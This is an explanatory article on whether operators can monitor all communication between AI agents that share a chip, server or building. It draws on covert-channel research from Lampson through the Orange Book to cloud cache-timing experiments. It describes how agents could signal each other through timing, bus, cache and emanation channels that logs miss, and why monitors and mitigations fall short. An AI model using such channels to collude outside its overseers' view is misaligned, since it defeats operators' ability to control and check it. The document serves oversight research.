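# Can all communication between AI agents on the same hardware or premises be monitored?

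## What counts as communication, and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as calling a tool or writing to another agent, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. Companies run these agents in teams, often on the same chip or server, or on separate machines in the same building. Such agents are co-located. Operators log the messages that agents send one another, and oversight that relies on these logs covers only what they record. Computer security researchers began studying a similar problem in the early 1970s, when several people's programs had to share one machine, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

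A logged channel is a path for messages that the operator provides and records. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a logging layer that could record messages between two agents on one server, such as a planner that designs software and a coder that writes it. When the planner hands over work, the layer stores one event for the sending and one for the receipt, and links the two. It also records which agent took each step and at which turn. For each call to the language model, it stores the model's name and, if the operator wants them, a preview of the prompt and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that reveals later changes to the text but not the text itself.

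The two agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. When the coder runs a heavy computation, the planner's work may slow down because both use the same processor. The server also gets warmer, its fans speed up and it draws more current. Such a change becomes a message if the coder causes it on purpose and the planner notices it and knows how to interpret it.

A log of messages would probably miss that exchange. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that such logs come either from code built into the agents' own software or from interception at a boundary, such as a gateway that every tool call has to cross. Either way, the log holds only what passes a point where someone put a recorder. Some logs also include delays and the use of computing resources, but a recorded delay doesn't show that an agent meant something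 by it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants a program owned by someone else, the service, to work on confidential data without the owner learning that data. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. If it leaks the data to its owner, Lampson observed, there is generally no sign that anything happened. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data, even if confinement stops some programs from working.

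His examples of leaks fall into three classes:

- **Storage channels** use anything that the operating system keeps, that the service can write and that an outsider can read. Files and stored messages are the plain cases. A less plain one is the lock that stops two programs from using a file at the same time, since an outsider can see whether the lock is on.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that somebody outside has to receive. Lampson's example is the bill, because the owner must get a copy and the amount can hide information. A strict format for bills cuts this to "a few bits or tens of bits", and getting to zero takes more drastic steps.
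- **Covert channels**, in his sense, are paths that nobody intended for information at all, such as the effect of the service on the load of the whole system.

Lampson then looked for conditions that would guarantee confinement. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, a condition that an AI agent fails if it keeps notes between tasks. Given that condition, total isolation, meaning that the program calls no other program, would be enough. But even reading a file involves a call to the operating system, so Lampson dismissed total isolation as impractical and replaced it with a weaker rule, which lets a confined program call any program that the customer trusts or that is also confined. The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, and it can be trusted only if it blocks every channel it might offer.

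Two more principles deal with the channels that remain. Under masking, the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers therefore write their own bills, and Lampson pointed out that industrial purchase orders work this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may refuse the job. Under enforcement, the operating system ensures that the program's effect on covert channels matches what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic.

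Lampson thought these principles might be feasible, but he acknowledged that all the channels must be listed before they can be blocked, and that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcement may also take a lot of resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage could use fewer by limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

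In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to the 1973 setting but supposes that the customer can check only whether a bill looks roughly plausible. She can then no longer dictate the bill, so masking fails and a cap on leakage is the only guarantee she has left. Callers of most AI agents are in the same position, because the agents produce free text and a caller who could fix every word in advance would have no use for the agent. Schroeder de Witt also argues that a cap on leaked bits does not necessarily limit harm, because capable agents can use the few bits they have for whatever does the most damage.

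### Covert channels, side channels and what they need

The vocabulary has changed since 1973. Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that Lampson used "covert" only for his third class, whereas later researchers apply it to both storage channels and timing channels. A timing channel conveys information through when something happens or how long it takes. Smuggling information inside a permitted message is now called information hiding. The official US definition of a covert channel, in NIST's glossary, is an unintended or unauthorized channel through which "two cooperating entities" pass information in violation of the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Because each agent may be doing only what it has permission to do, a monitor that looks for forbidden actions may find nothing.

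In a covert channel, two parties communicate deliberately, while a side channel is an unintended leak that an observer reads without the sender's cooperation. Szefer (2018), in *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses*, distinguishes them by the sender's intention, and the same hardware effect can produce either. A spy program that times its own work to learn what a neighbouring program is computing exploits a side channel. If the neighbour varies its work so that the spy will notice, the two have a covert channel. Covert channels between agents are harder to monitor, since the sender can choose when and how strongly to signal.

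Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) lists the minimum requirements for any such channel. Both processes must have access to the same property of a shared resource. The sender must be able to change that property, or the time the receiver needs to detect a change in it. The receiver must be able to detect the difference, which for a timing channel requires a clock or some other time reference. The two processes also need a way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order.

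Removing any one of these conditions closes the channel, so each suggests a defence. Part of the search for channels is routine. An analyst can list who can alter and who can observe each resource in a table, and discard the resources that fail. Deciding whether some workable scheme exists for the rest "requires imagination and insight into the system", in Kemmerer's words, and he claimed only that the method raises confidence, not that it finds every channel.

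One of Kemmerer's simplifications does not carry over to AI agents. He left out channels between processes that are allowed to communicate directly. The planner and the coder are allowed to communicate directly, but only through recorded channels, so an unrecorded path between them is still a concern.

How much two agents share depends on where they run, and there are roughly three degrees of it: one chip, one server, one building.

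Programs on one chip compete for the same parts. If two of them need the same arithmetic unit at the same moment, one has to wait, and the delay reveals something about the other. Programs also leave traces in the cache, the small fast memory next to the processor, and these traces speed up or slow down the next program that uses it. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Timing Attacks and Countermeasures on Contemporary Hardware* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) classifies attacks by the shared resource each one uses. Szefer reports that channels that use these effects reach hundreds of kilobits or even megabits per second under idealised conditions, and that the rate can drop sharply if the two programs do not run side by side for long enough. Chip designers have little reason to stop sharing parts between programs. Szefer cites a processor that runs two programs at once on shared units and is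 only about 6% larger than one that runs a single program.

Agents on different chips in one server don't share an arithmetic unit, but they may still share disks, memory and the buses that connect the parts. Millen mentions a channel that uses the arm of a disk drive, and others that use competition for a bus. The bus channels run at thousands of bits per second, and he calls them "nearly unavoidable".

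Separate machines in one building share no such parts, and if they are air-gapped, they have no network connection either. The remaining channels are physical emanations, meaning the radio waves, sound, light, heat or current that every machine gives off and that a nearby machine may be able to sense. Distance and walls matter a great deal for these channels, but not for two programs on the same processor.

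### Three questions inside the word "monitored"

An operator who claims to monitor all communication between agents may mean that it records every path, that a person or machine understands what the record holds, or that only a small part goes unrecorded. One of these can be true without the others.

Communication paths that a builder designs can be restricted and listed in advance. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports that agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in one process, so one hijacked agent has the whole system's permissions. Alhindi puts each agent in a separate compartment on top of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose security properties have been mathematically proved. Two agents can exchange work only over a link that the builder has declared, and anybody can read the full list of links before the system starts. But the proofs do not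 cover timing channels, and *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining the code that agents run on a developer's machine, also puts side channels out of scope. In both papers, therefore, "isolated" does not mean "unable to communicate".

Alhindi's system also shows how different the first two questions are. The kernel controls which agents may send messages to which others, but it does not read the messages. In one of Alhindi's examples, an email to a company's accounts department contains a hidden instruction. The agent that reads the email is allowed to pass it to the agent that checks invoices, which is allowed to pass it to the coordinator. An operator could log every step and still not see what happened. The hash in the planner's log is an extreme case because nobody can read it. Wang and colleagues write more generally that detailed logs "do not necessarily provide sufficient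 evidence".

What a monitor can detect also depends heavily on which part of the record it reads. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, acknowledges that "covert channels cannot be completely eliminated" and aims to limit them to a low rate that operators can model and watch. This is the easier of Lampson's options, from half a century earlier. The aim seems sensible, but the acceptable rate has to be given as a number.

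### How much a noisy channel can carry

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably. For a signal that arrives mixed with noise, Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved what engineers now call the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the channel lets through, which limits how fast a signal can change. S is the average power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the average power of the noise in the same band, so S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log₂ 8 is 3.

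A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. A signal confined to B hertz can carry 2B independent values per second. Noise blurs each value by about √N, and the received values span a range of about √(S + N), so the receiver can distinguish roughly √(1 + S/N) levels. Each value therefore carries about ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, and multiplying by 2B values per second gives the formula. Shannon called this kind of estimate crude, then proved the result exactly by treating each long signal as a point in a space of many dimensions. Noise shifts the received signal to somewhere in a small ball around that point, so the number of distinct messages is limited by how many of these balls fit inside the larger ball of all signals the receiver might pick up.

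By the theorem, a sufficiently elaborate code can make errors as rare as anyone likes if the transmission rate is below the channel's capacity, but no code can do this at rates above it.

Suppose the bandwidth is 1,000 hertz. If signal and noise are equally strong, S/N is 1, log₂ 2 is 1, and the capacity is 1,000 bits per second. If the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power, S/N is 0.01, log₂ 1.01 is about 0.0144, and the capacity is about 14 bits per second.

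Engineers usually state such ratios in decibels (dB). A power ratio in decibels is ten times its base-10 logarithm, so each factor of ten adds 10 dB, and equal powers give 0 dB. Attenuation, the weakening of a signal by distance, shielding or filters, is also measured in decibels, so successive attenuations can be added instead of multiplied. If a wall weakens a signal by 20 dB and a filter weakens it by another 20 dB, together they weaken it by 40 dB, a factor of 10,000.

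| Signal-to-noise ratio | In decibels | Capacity at 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 dB | about 6,660 bits per second |
| 1 | 0 dB | 1,000 bits per second |
| 0.01 | −20 dB | about 14 bits per second |
| 0.0001 | −40 dB | about 0.14 bits per second |

Each row has 20 dB less signal than the one above. The first 20 dB drop cuts the capacity to less than a sixth of its value in the row above, the second to about a seventieth, and the third to a hundredth. Shielding, which lowers S, and added noise, which raises N, therefore reduce capacity by the largest factor when the signal is already weak.

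The capacity never reaches zero, though, as long as any signal arrives. Shannon noted that two signals that differ only slightly become reliably distinguishable if the difference lasts long enough, because many weak pieces of evidence add up to near certainty. Lampson had the same theory in mind when he wrote that any effect a program has on system load, however small, could carry information.

A rate of 14 bits per second is well below the 100 bits per second that US government criteria once suggested as a high rate for a hidden channel. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, often come to hundreds of gigabytes, and sending 500 gigabytes at 14 bits per second would take about nine thousand years. But a day at that rate is enough to send about 1.2 million bits, or some 25,000 words of plain text, and the 512-bit encryption key in Millen's example would take about 37 seconds.

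The formula gives an upper limit on a real sender's rate. Shannon calculated that simple signalling schemes needed about 8 dB more power than the ideal, and coming closer to the ideal means ever longer delays. The formula assumes noise that is random and equally strong at all frequencies, and Shannon showed that no other noise of the same power hampers a sender more. A defender who jams a channel with any other kind of noise may therefore leave it with more capacity than the formula predicts. Channels inside a processor do not come with a signal power in watts to put into the formula, so researchers have to measure their rates by experiment. According to Szefer, those rates range from near the theoretical maximum to almost nothing, depending on how people use the machine.

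The formula applies to one path at a time, and only after somebody has found the path and measured its bandwidth, signal and noise. An operator can add up the results for every known path, but the total leaves out any path that nobody has thought of, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list them all.

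## How the US government rated hidden channels

The best-known limits on covert channels come from the US military, which wanted computers that could hold information at several levels of secrecy. Such a multilevel system might store both secret and unclassified files and serve users who are allowed to see only some of them. In December 1985 the Department of Defense (1985) adopted a standard for rating these systems, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

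The department required developers to find and measure covert channels, and advised them to limit the fast ones and make the use of the others visible to administrators. It did not demand that nothing leak, as a standard in the spirit of Lampson's note might have. It accepted that any multilevel system contains slow covert channels that are "deeply ingrained in the system design", and that reducing a channel's rate below a certain point often slows the machine for its legitimate users too.

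### What B2, B3 and A1 required

The Orange Book had four divisions, from D for minimal protection up to A for verified protection, with numbered classes within most of them. Covert channels first came up at class B2, which required the developer to search thoroughly for storage channels, such as a visible file lock, and to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that enforces the security rules, had to be able to record the events that such channels rely on. The developer also had to explain the trade-offs in restricting the channels, state the rate of every known storage channel that the audit log could not catch, and show test results for any methods the system used to slow channels.

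Class B3 extended the search to all covert channels, including timing channels. A B3 system also had to monitor for a build-up of security events that might indicate an imminent violation, alert an administrator, and stop the activity if it continued. Class A1 added no new features but required formal methods, which analyze the design mathematically. The developer had to justify every identified channel that remained in the system.

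Even at A1, the Department of Defense required auditing only for storage channels. Developers had to look for timing channels and estimate how fast they were, but they didn't have to make the system log their use. This matters for AI agents on one chip because many of the channels between them, such as competition for an arithmetic unit, are timing channels.

### The thresholds

A short guideline at the back of the Orange Book suggests what data rate is too high for a hidden channel. The Orange Book calls this rate "bandwidth" and measures it in bits per second, not in hertz as in Shannon's formula.

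The Department of Defense considered a hidden channel's rate high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally printed its output. A maximum rate below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings, because removing channels that slow could cost a great deal. Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. The department expected some systems to keep channels of 1 bit per second or more to maintain performance, and regarded auditing as the way to catch serious leaks through them.

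A megabyte is 8 million bits, so sending one at 100 bits per second takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 bit per second it takes 93 days. The last column of the table shows how long a 64-bit encryption key, a common size at the time, would take at the same rates.

| Rate | Guidance of 1985 | One megabyte | A 64-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | high above this rate | 22 hours | 0.6 seconds |
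| 1 bit per second | usually acceptable below this rate | 93 days | 64 seconds |
| 0.1 bits per second | audit above this rate where possible | 2.5 years | 11 minutes |

No class required any particular rate. Millen recalled that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines", and that the guidelines kept changing. That is true of the numbers, but anyone who wanted the rating had to search for hidden channels and measure them. Millen also pointed out that the figure of 100 was based on teletype terminals, few of which were left by 1999.

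The government's own experts did not strongly defend the numbers either. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center, which had created the criteria, published *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (NCSC-TG-030), written mainly by Gligor (1993). It says the suggested values "are not justified based on any specific policy". They were based on concern about slowing systems down and on the speed of old terminals.

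### Finding the channels

The guide tells analysts to find every variable inside the trusted computing base that would let information flow against the security rules.

Which flows count as covert therefore depends on the rules. Gligor compares two. A multilevel rule lets information move from a less secret program to a more secret one, so only paths in the opposite direction are covert. A separation rule forbids any flow between two programs, so more paths may count as covert. An operator who wants every message between two AI agents to pass through a log has set a rule of the second kind. Gligor also notes that hidden channels are irrelevant where programs can release information by ordinary means. If an agent can write anything to a shared file that nobody checks, there is little to gain from studying the processor's timing.

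The simplest way to search for hidden channels is Kemmerer's table of shared resources, which an analyst can fill in from a system's manuals alone. Gligor tested this approach on Secure Xenix, a hardened version of the Unix operating system. For three internal variables, he filled in the table from the manuals and compared it with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. More than half of the entries for the operations they did reveal were incomplete.

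Automated tools tended to err in the other direction, by raising false alarms. A flow analyser checks a specification or program line by line and flags every place where information might move from a more secret variable to a less secret one. On SCOMP, a secure system made by Honeywell, such a tool left 68 flows that it could not prove safe, and only 14 caused covert channels. In one twenty-line program, another tool flagged 117 illegal flows, all but one of them false. Adding an analysis of what the code means removes many of these false alarms, but doing that by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

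A third approach tries to prove that no flow exists. In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, which compares what a program sees with what it would have seen if another program had never done anything. Let w be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from program Y. Write Y(w) for the output that Y then receives, and w/X for the same sequence with all of program X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

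Y(w) = Y(w/X)

If this holds, X cannot send anything to Y through the system as modeled. The condition covers the whole history of inputs, so it rules out delayed effects as well as immediate ones. In practice, analysts examine one step at a time and show that nothing X enters can change the part of the system's state that Y can observe, now or later. Gligor thought the method worked best for showing that well-separated programs are isolated, and poorly for kernels with many shared variables. It also needs a formal specification or source code, and in 1993 no automated tool could handle a system of significant size.

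Gligor wrote that covert channels will appear as long as programs at different security levels share processors, buses or memory, whatever the trusted software's specification is. He called these channels fundamental. Designers can sometimes remove channels that do depend on the specification by changing how an operation behaves, though existing programs may rely on the old behaviour. Giving each processor its own cache reduces competition for the bus but does not remove the fundamental channels.

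### Estimating a rate

Once analysts have a list of channels, they work out how fast each one could carry data in the worst case. They assume that nothing else runs on the machine, that the signal has no noise and that the two programs spend no time coordinating. Other programs can cut a real channel's rate by up to about 75%, according to Gligor, but they may not be running when the leak happens, so a safe estimate ignores them.

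The exact method, which Millen developed from Shannon's theory, counts messages. If N(t) is the number of different messages that a sender can transmit in exactly t seconds, the capacity is

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t grows without limit.

A simpler estimate takes the average time for one bit. The sender needs a time Ts to change the shared variable, the receiver needs a time Tr to read it and prepare for the next bit, and the processor has to switch between the two programs twice, which takes Tcs each time. The rate is then

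B = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

One channel used an internal table in Secure Xenix, running on an IBM PS/2. On average, it took 3.05 milliseconds to change the variable, 12.1 to read it and 3 for each switch. Sending one bit, with two switches, takes 21.15 milliseconds, or about 47 bits per second. Millen's method gives 47.6. A second channel took 1.75 seconds per bit, or 0.57 bits per second, mostly because one operation was very slow. Under the 1985 guideline, the first channel needs a remedy, and the second is tolerable but worth auditing.

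These estimates apply to one machine and one channel. Timings change with the processor, the amount of memory and the configuration, so Gligor told developers to specify all of these and make their measurements repeatable. He also warned that programs can use several channels together. Adding the rates of channels that run in parallel gives an approximate total, so a hundred channels that each stay just under 1 bit per second could together approach the rate the department called high. The Orange Book neither required nor recommended that developers consider combined rates, but an AI operator who runs hundreds of agents on shared hardware would have to.

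### Removing, slowing and auditing

*Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* gives three ways to deal with a known channel, of which the most thorough is to remove it. If two programs communicate by using up a shared pool of memory, the designer can give each a fixed share in advance, though one program's memory may then sit idle while the other runs short. A bus can't be divided this way, but the system can divide its use by time, so that programs at different security levels never run at the same moment. On a machine with several processors, that can leave all but one of them idle in the worst case. To remove the channel through Lampson's bill, the system can set fixed limits on use instead of itemising charges, a change the guide describes as not particularly troublesome.

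If removing a channel is impractical, the designer can lower its rate with noise or delay. Many systems number their running programs in order, which creates a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Choosing the numbers at random makes that rate negligible with hardly any effect on the system. Running extra programs that disturb the shared variables at random is less effective, because it removes at most about 75% of a typical channel's rate and slows the whole system. Delay works best for channels that depend on error messages, such as the error given when a shared resource has run out. These errors are rare in ordinary work, so a pause before each one hardly affects anyone until somebody tries to use the channel. Where the relevant operation is common, the delay slows everyone. Reducing the 47-bit-per-second channel to 1 bit per second would mean adding almost a full second for every bit.

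The third method leaves the channel open and relies on audit to discourage people from using it. According to Gligor, the log has to identify each use, along with the sender and the receiver, users must not be able to bypass it, and it must not raise false alarms. Few systems came close to meeting these requirements. The same operation can be part of a covert channel or ordinary work depending on the state of the system at that moment, and the audit records of the time did not contain the variable needed to tell which it was. Even a good log does not usually reveal the content of a leak, because the sender can encrypt it first. An auditor who finds that somebody used a channel can estimate how much went through, but generally cannot tell information from noise. Gligor considered audit impractical for some timing channels in shared hardware.

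The Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit covert channels, so an administrator could leave auditing off. Gligor remarked that this limits the value of auditing as a deterrent.

### Why the guide wanted no fixed number

*Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*'s most useful criticism of the thresholds is that the same rate can be harmless in one setting and ruinous in another. Its first example is a system that processes 10,000 classified satellite images, each 512 by 512 pixels at 8 bits per pixel, or about 2.1 million bits. Through a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, one image takes about 200 seconds to leak. A leaker could therefore send about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which would give auditors plenty of time to notice. The guide concludes that a limit of 10,000 bits per second or even more would be acceptable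 for this system.

The other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for a working session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the Orange Book, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. The guide proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before all of it leaks. The limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

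Both cases have counterparts in AI, where model weights are bulky like the images and a password or short instruction is small like the key. The damage such short messages can do is a separate objection to rate limits. The 1993 guide concluded that nobody can set the limit while designing the system. It recommended that the people who approve a system for a particular use set the limit after studying the threat there, and that administrators be able to adjust the delays.

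### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation designed its VAX security kernel for an A1 rating. The kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems run on one computer as if each had the machine to itself.

The most troublesome channel was in the hardware. Several processors shared one bus to the memory, so heavy use by one of them slowed the others. Access controls stopped a processor from reading memory that it was not cleared for, but could not hide the slowdown. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, put the rate at more than 1,000 bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a megabyte takes a little over two hours to send. Gray explained that the danger was a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that its users don't know about, because cleared users who wanted to leak secrets could more easily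 "pass notes in the park". With AI agents, the program itself may be the party trying to communicate, and it can't meet anyone in person.

In 1991, Wei-Ming Hu, an engineer at Digital, described a remedy called fuzzy time. Since a timing channel depends on a clock, he made every clock available to a program noisy. A program can also judge time from other regular events, such as the completion of a disk operation or the arrival of data, so the kernel intercepted these too. It held them back and delivered them together at the next tick of its own clock, which ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The kernel also rounded the time of day shown to programs to a tenth of a second and updated it only at these ticks.

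This limited the receiver to about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000 or more. It also kept the sender from knowing when the receiver's readings began and ended, because each processor had its own random clock. Hu argued that packing more information into each reading did not make up for the loss, because the channel's rate grows only logarithmically with the number of possible signals but falls in direct proportion to the clock rate.

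Digital reported that fuzzy time reduced the channel's rate to less than 10 bits per second and used 5–6% of processor time on its benchmarks. If the reported rate is right, this was at least a hundredfold reduction. The rate was still above the 1 bit per second that the Orange Book called acceptable.

Gray, who worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, asked Digital's team where the 10 came from. They had written a sending and a receiving program and timed them on the real system. Such a test shows that a channel can carry at least the measured rate, but a better pair of programs might exceed it. Finding an upper limit would require calculating the channel's capacity, which Digital's team believed to be intractable, and Gray's own attempts failed. The calculation has to find the best probability for every possible input history, and even a tenth of a second of activity on the bus allows 2¹⁰⁰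 of them, more than 10³⁰.

Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, pointed out that the channel's capacity depends on what one assumes about its environment. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, used a mathematical model instead of a test. With the kernel's average interval of 20 milliseconds, the model predicts a remaining covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Trostle suggested countermeasures, including a redesign of the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. The prediction does not refute Digital's measurement, since it comes from a model and may concern a different channel. But it is five times the figure Digital measured for the bus, which suggests that "less than 10" was too low for the system as a whole.

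The 5–6% figure covers only throughput, the total amount of work the machine gets done. Every disk request had to wait for a tick, and so did the reply, which must have slowed programs that use the disk a lot. Gray found no analysis of this delay. Programs that need precise time, such as control systems, might not be able to run under fuzzy time at all. The method also used so much random data that the designers chose a faster but weaker random number generator, and anyone who could predict its output would undo much of the protection. Fuzzy time also relied on slowing communication in the permitted direction, from less secret programs to more secret ones, which some databases need to be fast. The developers planned to let virtual machines share memory for such communication, with its timing blurred as well, but Digital cancelled the project before they had built this feature.

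Gray proposed an alternative he called probabilistic partitioning. Programs keep an accurate clock, and every 10 milliseconds the hardware randomly picks a secure or an insecure mode for the bus. The operator sets how often each mode occurs. The scheme is simple enough to analyse, so operators can see exactly how much performance they must give up for a given level of security. They can also close the channel completely by accepting the full slowdown, a guarantee that fuzzy time did not offer.

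### What remained by 1999, and what NIST asks now

In 1999, Millen recalled proving mathematically, two decades earlier, that an experimental secure kernel obeyed its access rules, then learning from its designer that a program could still signal through the disk quota. By 1999, researchers had good theories of why such channels exist. They had also built several tools to search for them, but developers used the tools only a few times because they needed formal specifications, which "no real programmer liked to write". Kemmerer's table did better because it required less from developers.

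Millen listed as remedies fuzzy time and the Data Pump, a Naval Research Laboratory device that adds random delays to the acknowledgements a secret system sends back to a less secret one. The crudest option was a setting that makes every system call take longer, which can reduce the channel's rate as far as an administrator likes but also slows the machine. Proctor and Neumann proposed a shared disk server with no covert channels, but nobody built it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* recommends a similar separation, in which each processor handles only one level of secrecy and the multilevel system consists of many such processors. For AI agents, that would mean running those that must not communicate on separate machines, so they would no longer share a chip, though they could still be in the same building.

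Millen also discussed whether anyone had ever used a covert channel in a real attack. Doing so is hard, because the attacker has to plant a program, have it locate the data and run a receiver at the same time, without setting off alarms. Millen reported that Bob Morris had answered the question at a workshop with one word, "Yes". Millen gave no details, so the answer shows little about how common such attacks were.

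The surviving official requirement is control SC-31 in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of security controls. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control requires an organisation to identify which parts of its system's communications could serve as covert channels and to estimate their maximum rates. The organisation decides whether to look at storage channels, timing channels or both. SC-31 is not part of NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, the standard sets of controls for systems of rising importance, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

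NIST considers covert channel analysis worthwhile where information might cross between security domains, for instance in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* also lists optional additions. An organisation can test which of the channels it has found are exploitable, and can reduce their maximum rates to values it chooses. In a third addition, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *SC-31(3)*, NIST asks organisations to measure selected channels in the system's real operating environment, much as the 1993 guide had advised for its limits. SC-31 does not include the 1985 thresholds, so an AI company that adopted it with all its additions would still have to set its own maximum rates.

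## Programs on shared processors: experiments in clouds and on AI chips

An operator who adopts SC-31 has to estimate how fast hidden channels in its system could carry data. Researchers have measured many such channels between programs that share a server, first on Amazon's public cloud and later on the graphics chips that run most AI models.

### Why isolated programs slow each other down

A cloud provider rents out virtual machines and runs several of them on one physical server. A hypervisor, the kind of software layer that Digital built for the VAX, keeps each virtual machine out of the others' memory. The virtual machines still share the server's hardware, which is largely why cloud computing is cheap.

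Programs in different virtual machines still compete for the cache and for the links that join processors, graphics chips and memory. They also compete for the memory controller, which handles every read from main memory, so two programs that use memory heavily wait for each other.

As with the shared bus on the VAX, access controls can't hide these delays, because each program only times its own work.

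### Amazon's cloud from 2009 to 2017

A stranger who wants to exploit these delays first has to get onto the same physical server as the target. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested how hard that was on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Customers could not choose a server, but the placement software followed predictable patterns. Over 18 days the team launched 1,785 virtual machines with little targeting, and these shared physical servers with 141 of 1,686 candidate web servers, or 8.4%.

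Aiming at one target worked better. Virtual machines that started at about the same time often ended up on the same server, so the team started a target of its own and launched 20 more machines from another account within about five minutes. In 12 of 30 attempts (40%), at least one ended up on the target's server. A small virtual machine cost 10 cents an hour, so an attempt cost about $2 if all 20 ran for an hour.

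Microsoft's blog post *New Type of Cloud Computing Vulnerability?* reports that Amazon, a competitor, maintained that the techniques would not work in practice. The placement tests did work on Amazon's live service. Amazon's objection is fairer when applied to the researchers' most alarming idea, timing the keystrokes of a neighbour's user, which they had tried only on a similar machine of their own. The dispute matters less for AI agents, since an operator who runs a team of agents on one server has already placed them together.

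When two of their virtual machines shared a server, Ristenpart and colleagues could send about 0.2 bits per second between them through the cache. Channels through the memory bus and the hard disk carried 0.006 and 0.0005 bits per second, though nobody had tried to make those two fast. All three rates are well under the Orange Book's acceptable rate of 1 bit per second. Like Gligor, they saw little threat from covert channels where two programs can communicate over the network, but thought such channels became significant where a system is supposed to forbid communication.

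Many people dismissed the problem because the rates were low. In 2012, Wu, Xu and Wang explained in *Whispers in the Hyper-space* why the cache had performed so badly. Virtual machines cannot easily tell which part of the cache they are using, the hypervisor keeps interrupting them, and two processors in one server may not share a cache. The processors do share a path to memory, and heavy traffic on it affects the whole server.

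In their laboratory, Wu and his co-authors sent a kilobyte 50 times between two virtual machines through this path. The rate averaged about 747 bits per second, with errors in 0.09% of the data. On EC2 the channel began at 344 bits per second. But Amazon's scheduler limits how much processor time a busy virtual machine gets, and it apparently soon throttled both ends, after which the channel had too many errors to be useful. A slower version with more error correction kept working despite the throttling, averaging 108 bits per second with an error rate of 0.75%.

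That rate is slightly above the one the Orange Book called high, and it comes from a commercial service whose provider was limiting both programs for its own reasons.

In 2017, Maurice, Weber and colleagues used the cache again in *Hello from the Other Side* and sent 9 megabytes of image data on EC2 without errors. The rate was 45 kilobytes per second, or about 362,000 bits per second, which was thousands of times higher than five years earlier. Both virtual machines had to be on the same processor, though they could use different cores. When the team ran a very heavy artificial load on a third virtual machine, the rate fell only to 34 kilobytes per second, still without errors, although some earlier researchers had assumed that the activity of other programs would make such a channel useless. But if the load began before the two programs had found each other, it stopped them from making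 contact.

Between 2009 and 2017, the best published rate on one company's cloud rose by a factor of about 1.8 million. Newer processors may account for some of the increase, but both later teams succeeded mainly by finding better methods. A measured rate is not an upper limit, as Gray had objected to Digital's test on the VAX.

### What cloud providers changed

Providers responded by removing some kinds of sharing. According to Wu and colleagues, by 2012 they commonly switched off hyper-threading, which runs two programs on one processor core at once. Cache channels on machines with hyper-threading had reached hundreds of kilobytes per second. Some providers also disabled memory deduplication, which keeps a single copy of data that several customers have in memory. The fastest laboratory channels that Maurice and colleagues list, at up to 496 kilobytes per second, depend on this kind of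 shared memory. Their own channel depends on neither feature, so neither change would have stopped it.

Amazon also began to sell dedicated instances, which are virtual machines on servers that no other customer uses. Wu's team thought this was stricter than necessary and suggested a cheaper rule: at most two customers share a server, and each knows who the other will be. Covert channels would remain, but an attacker could no longer reach a target of its choice. The rule would not stop two agents that belong to the same customer from using such channels.

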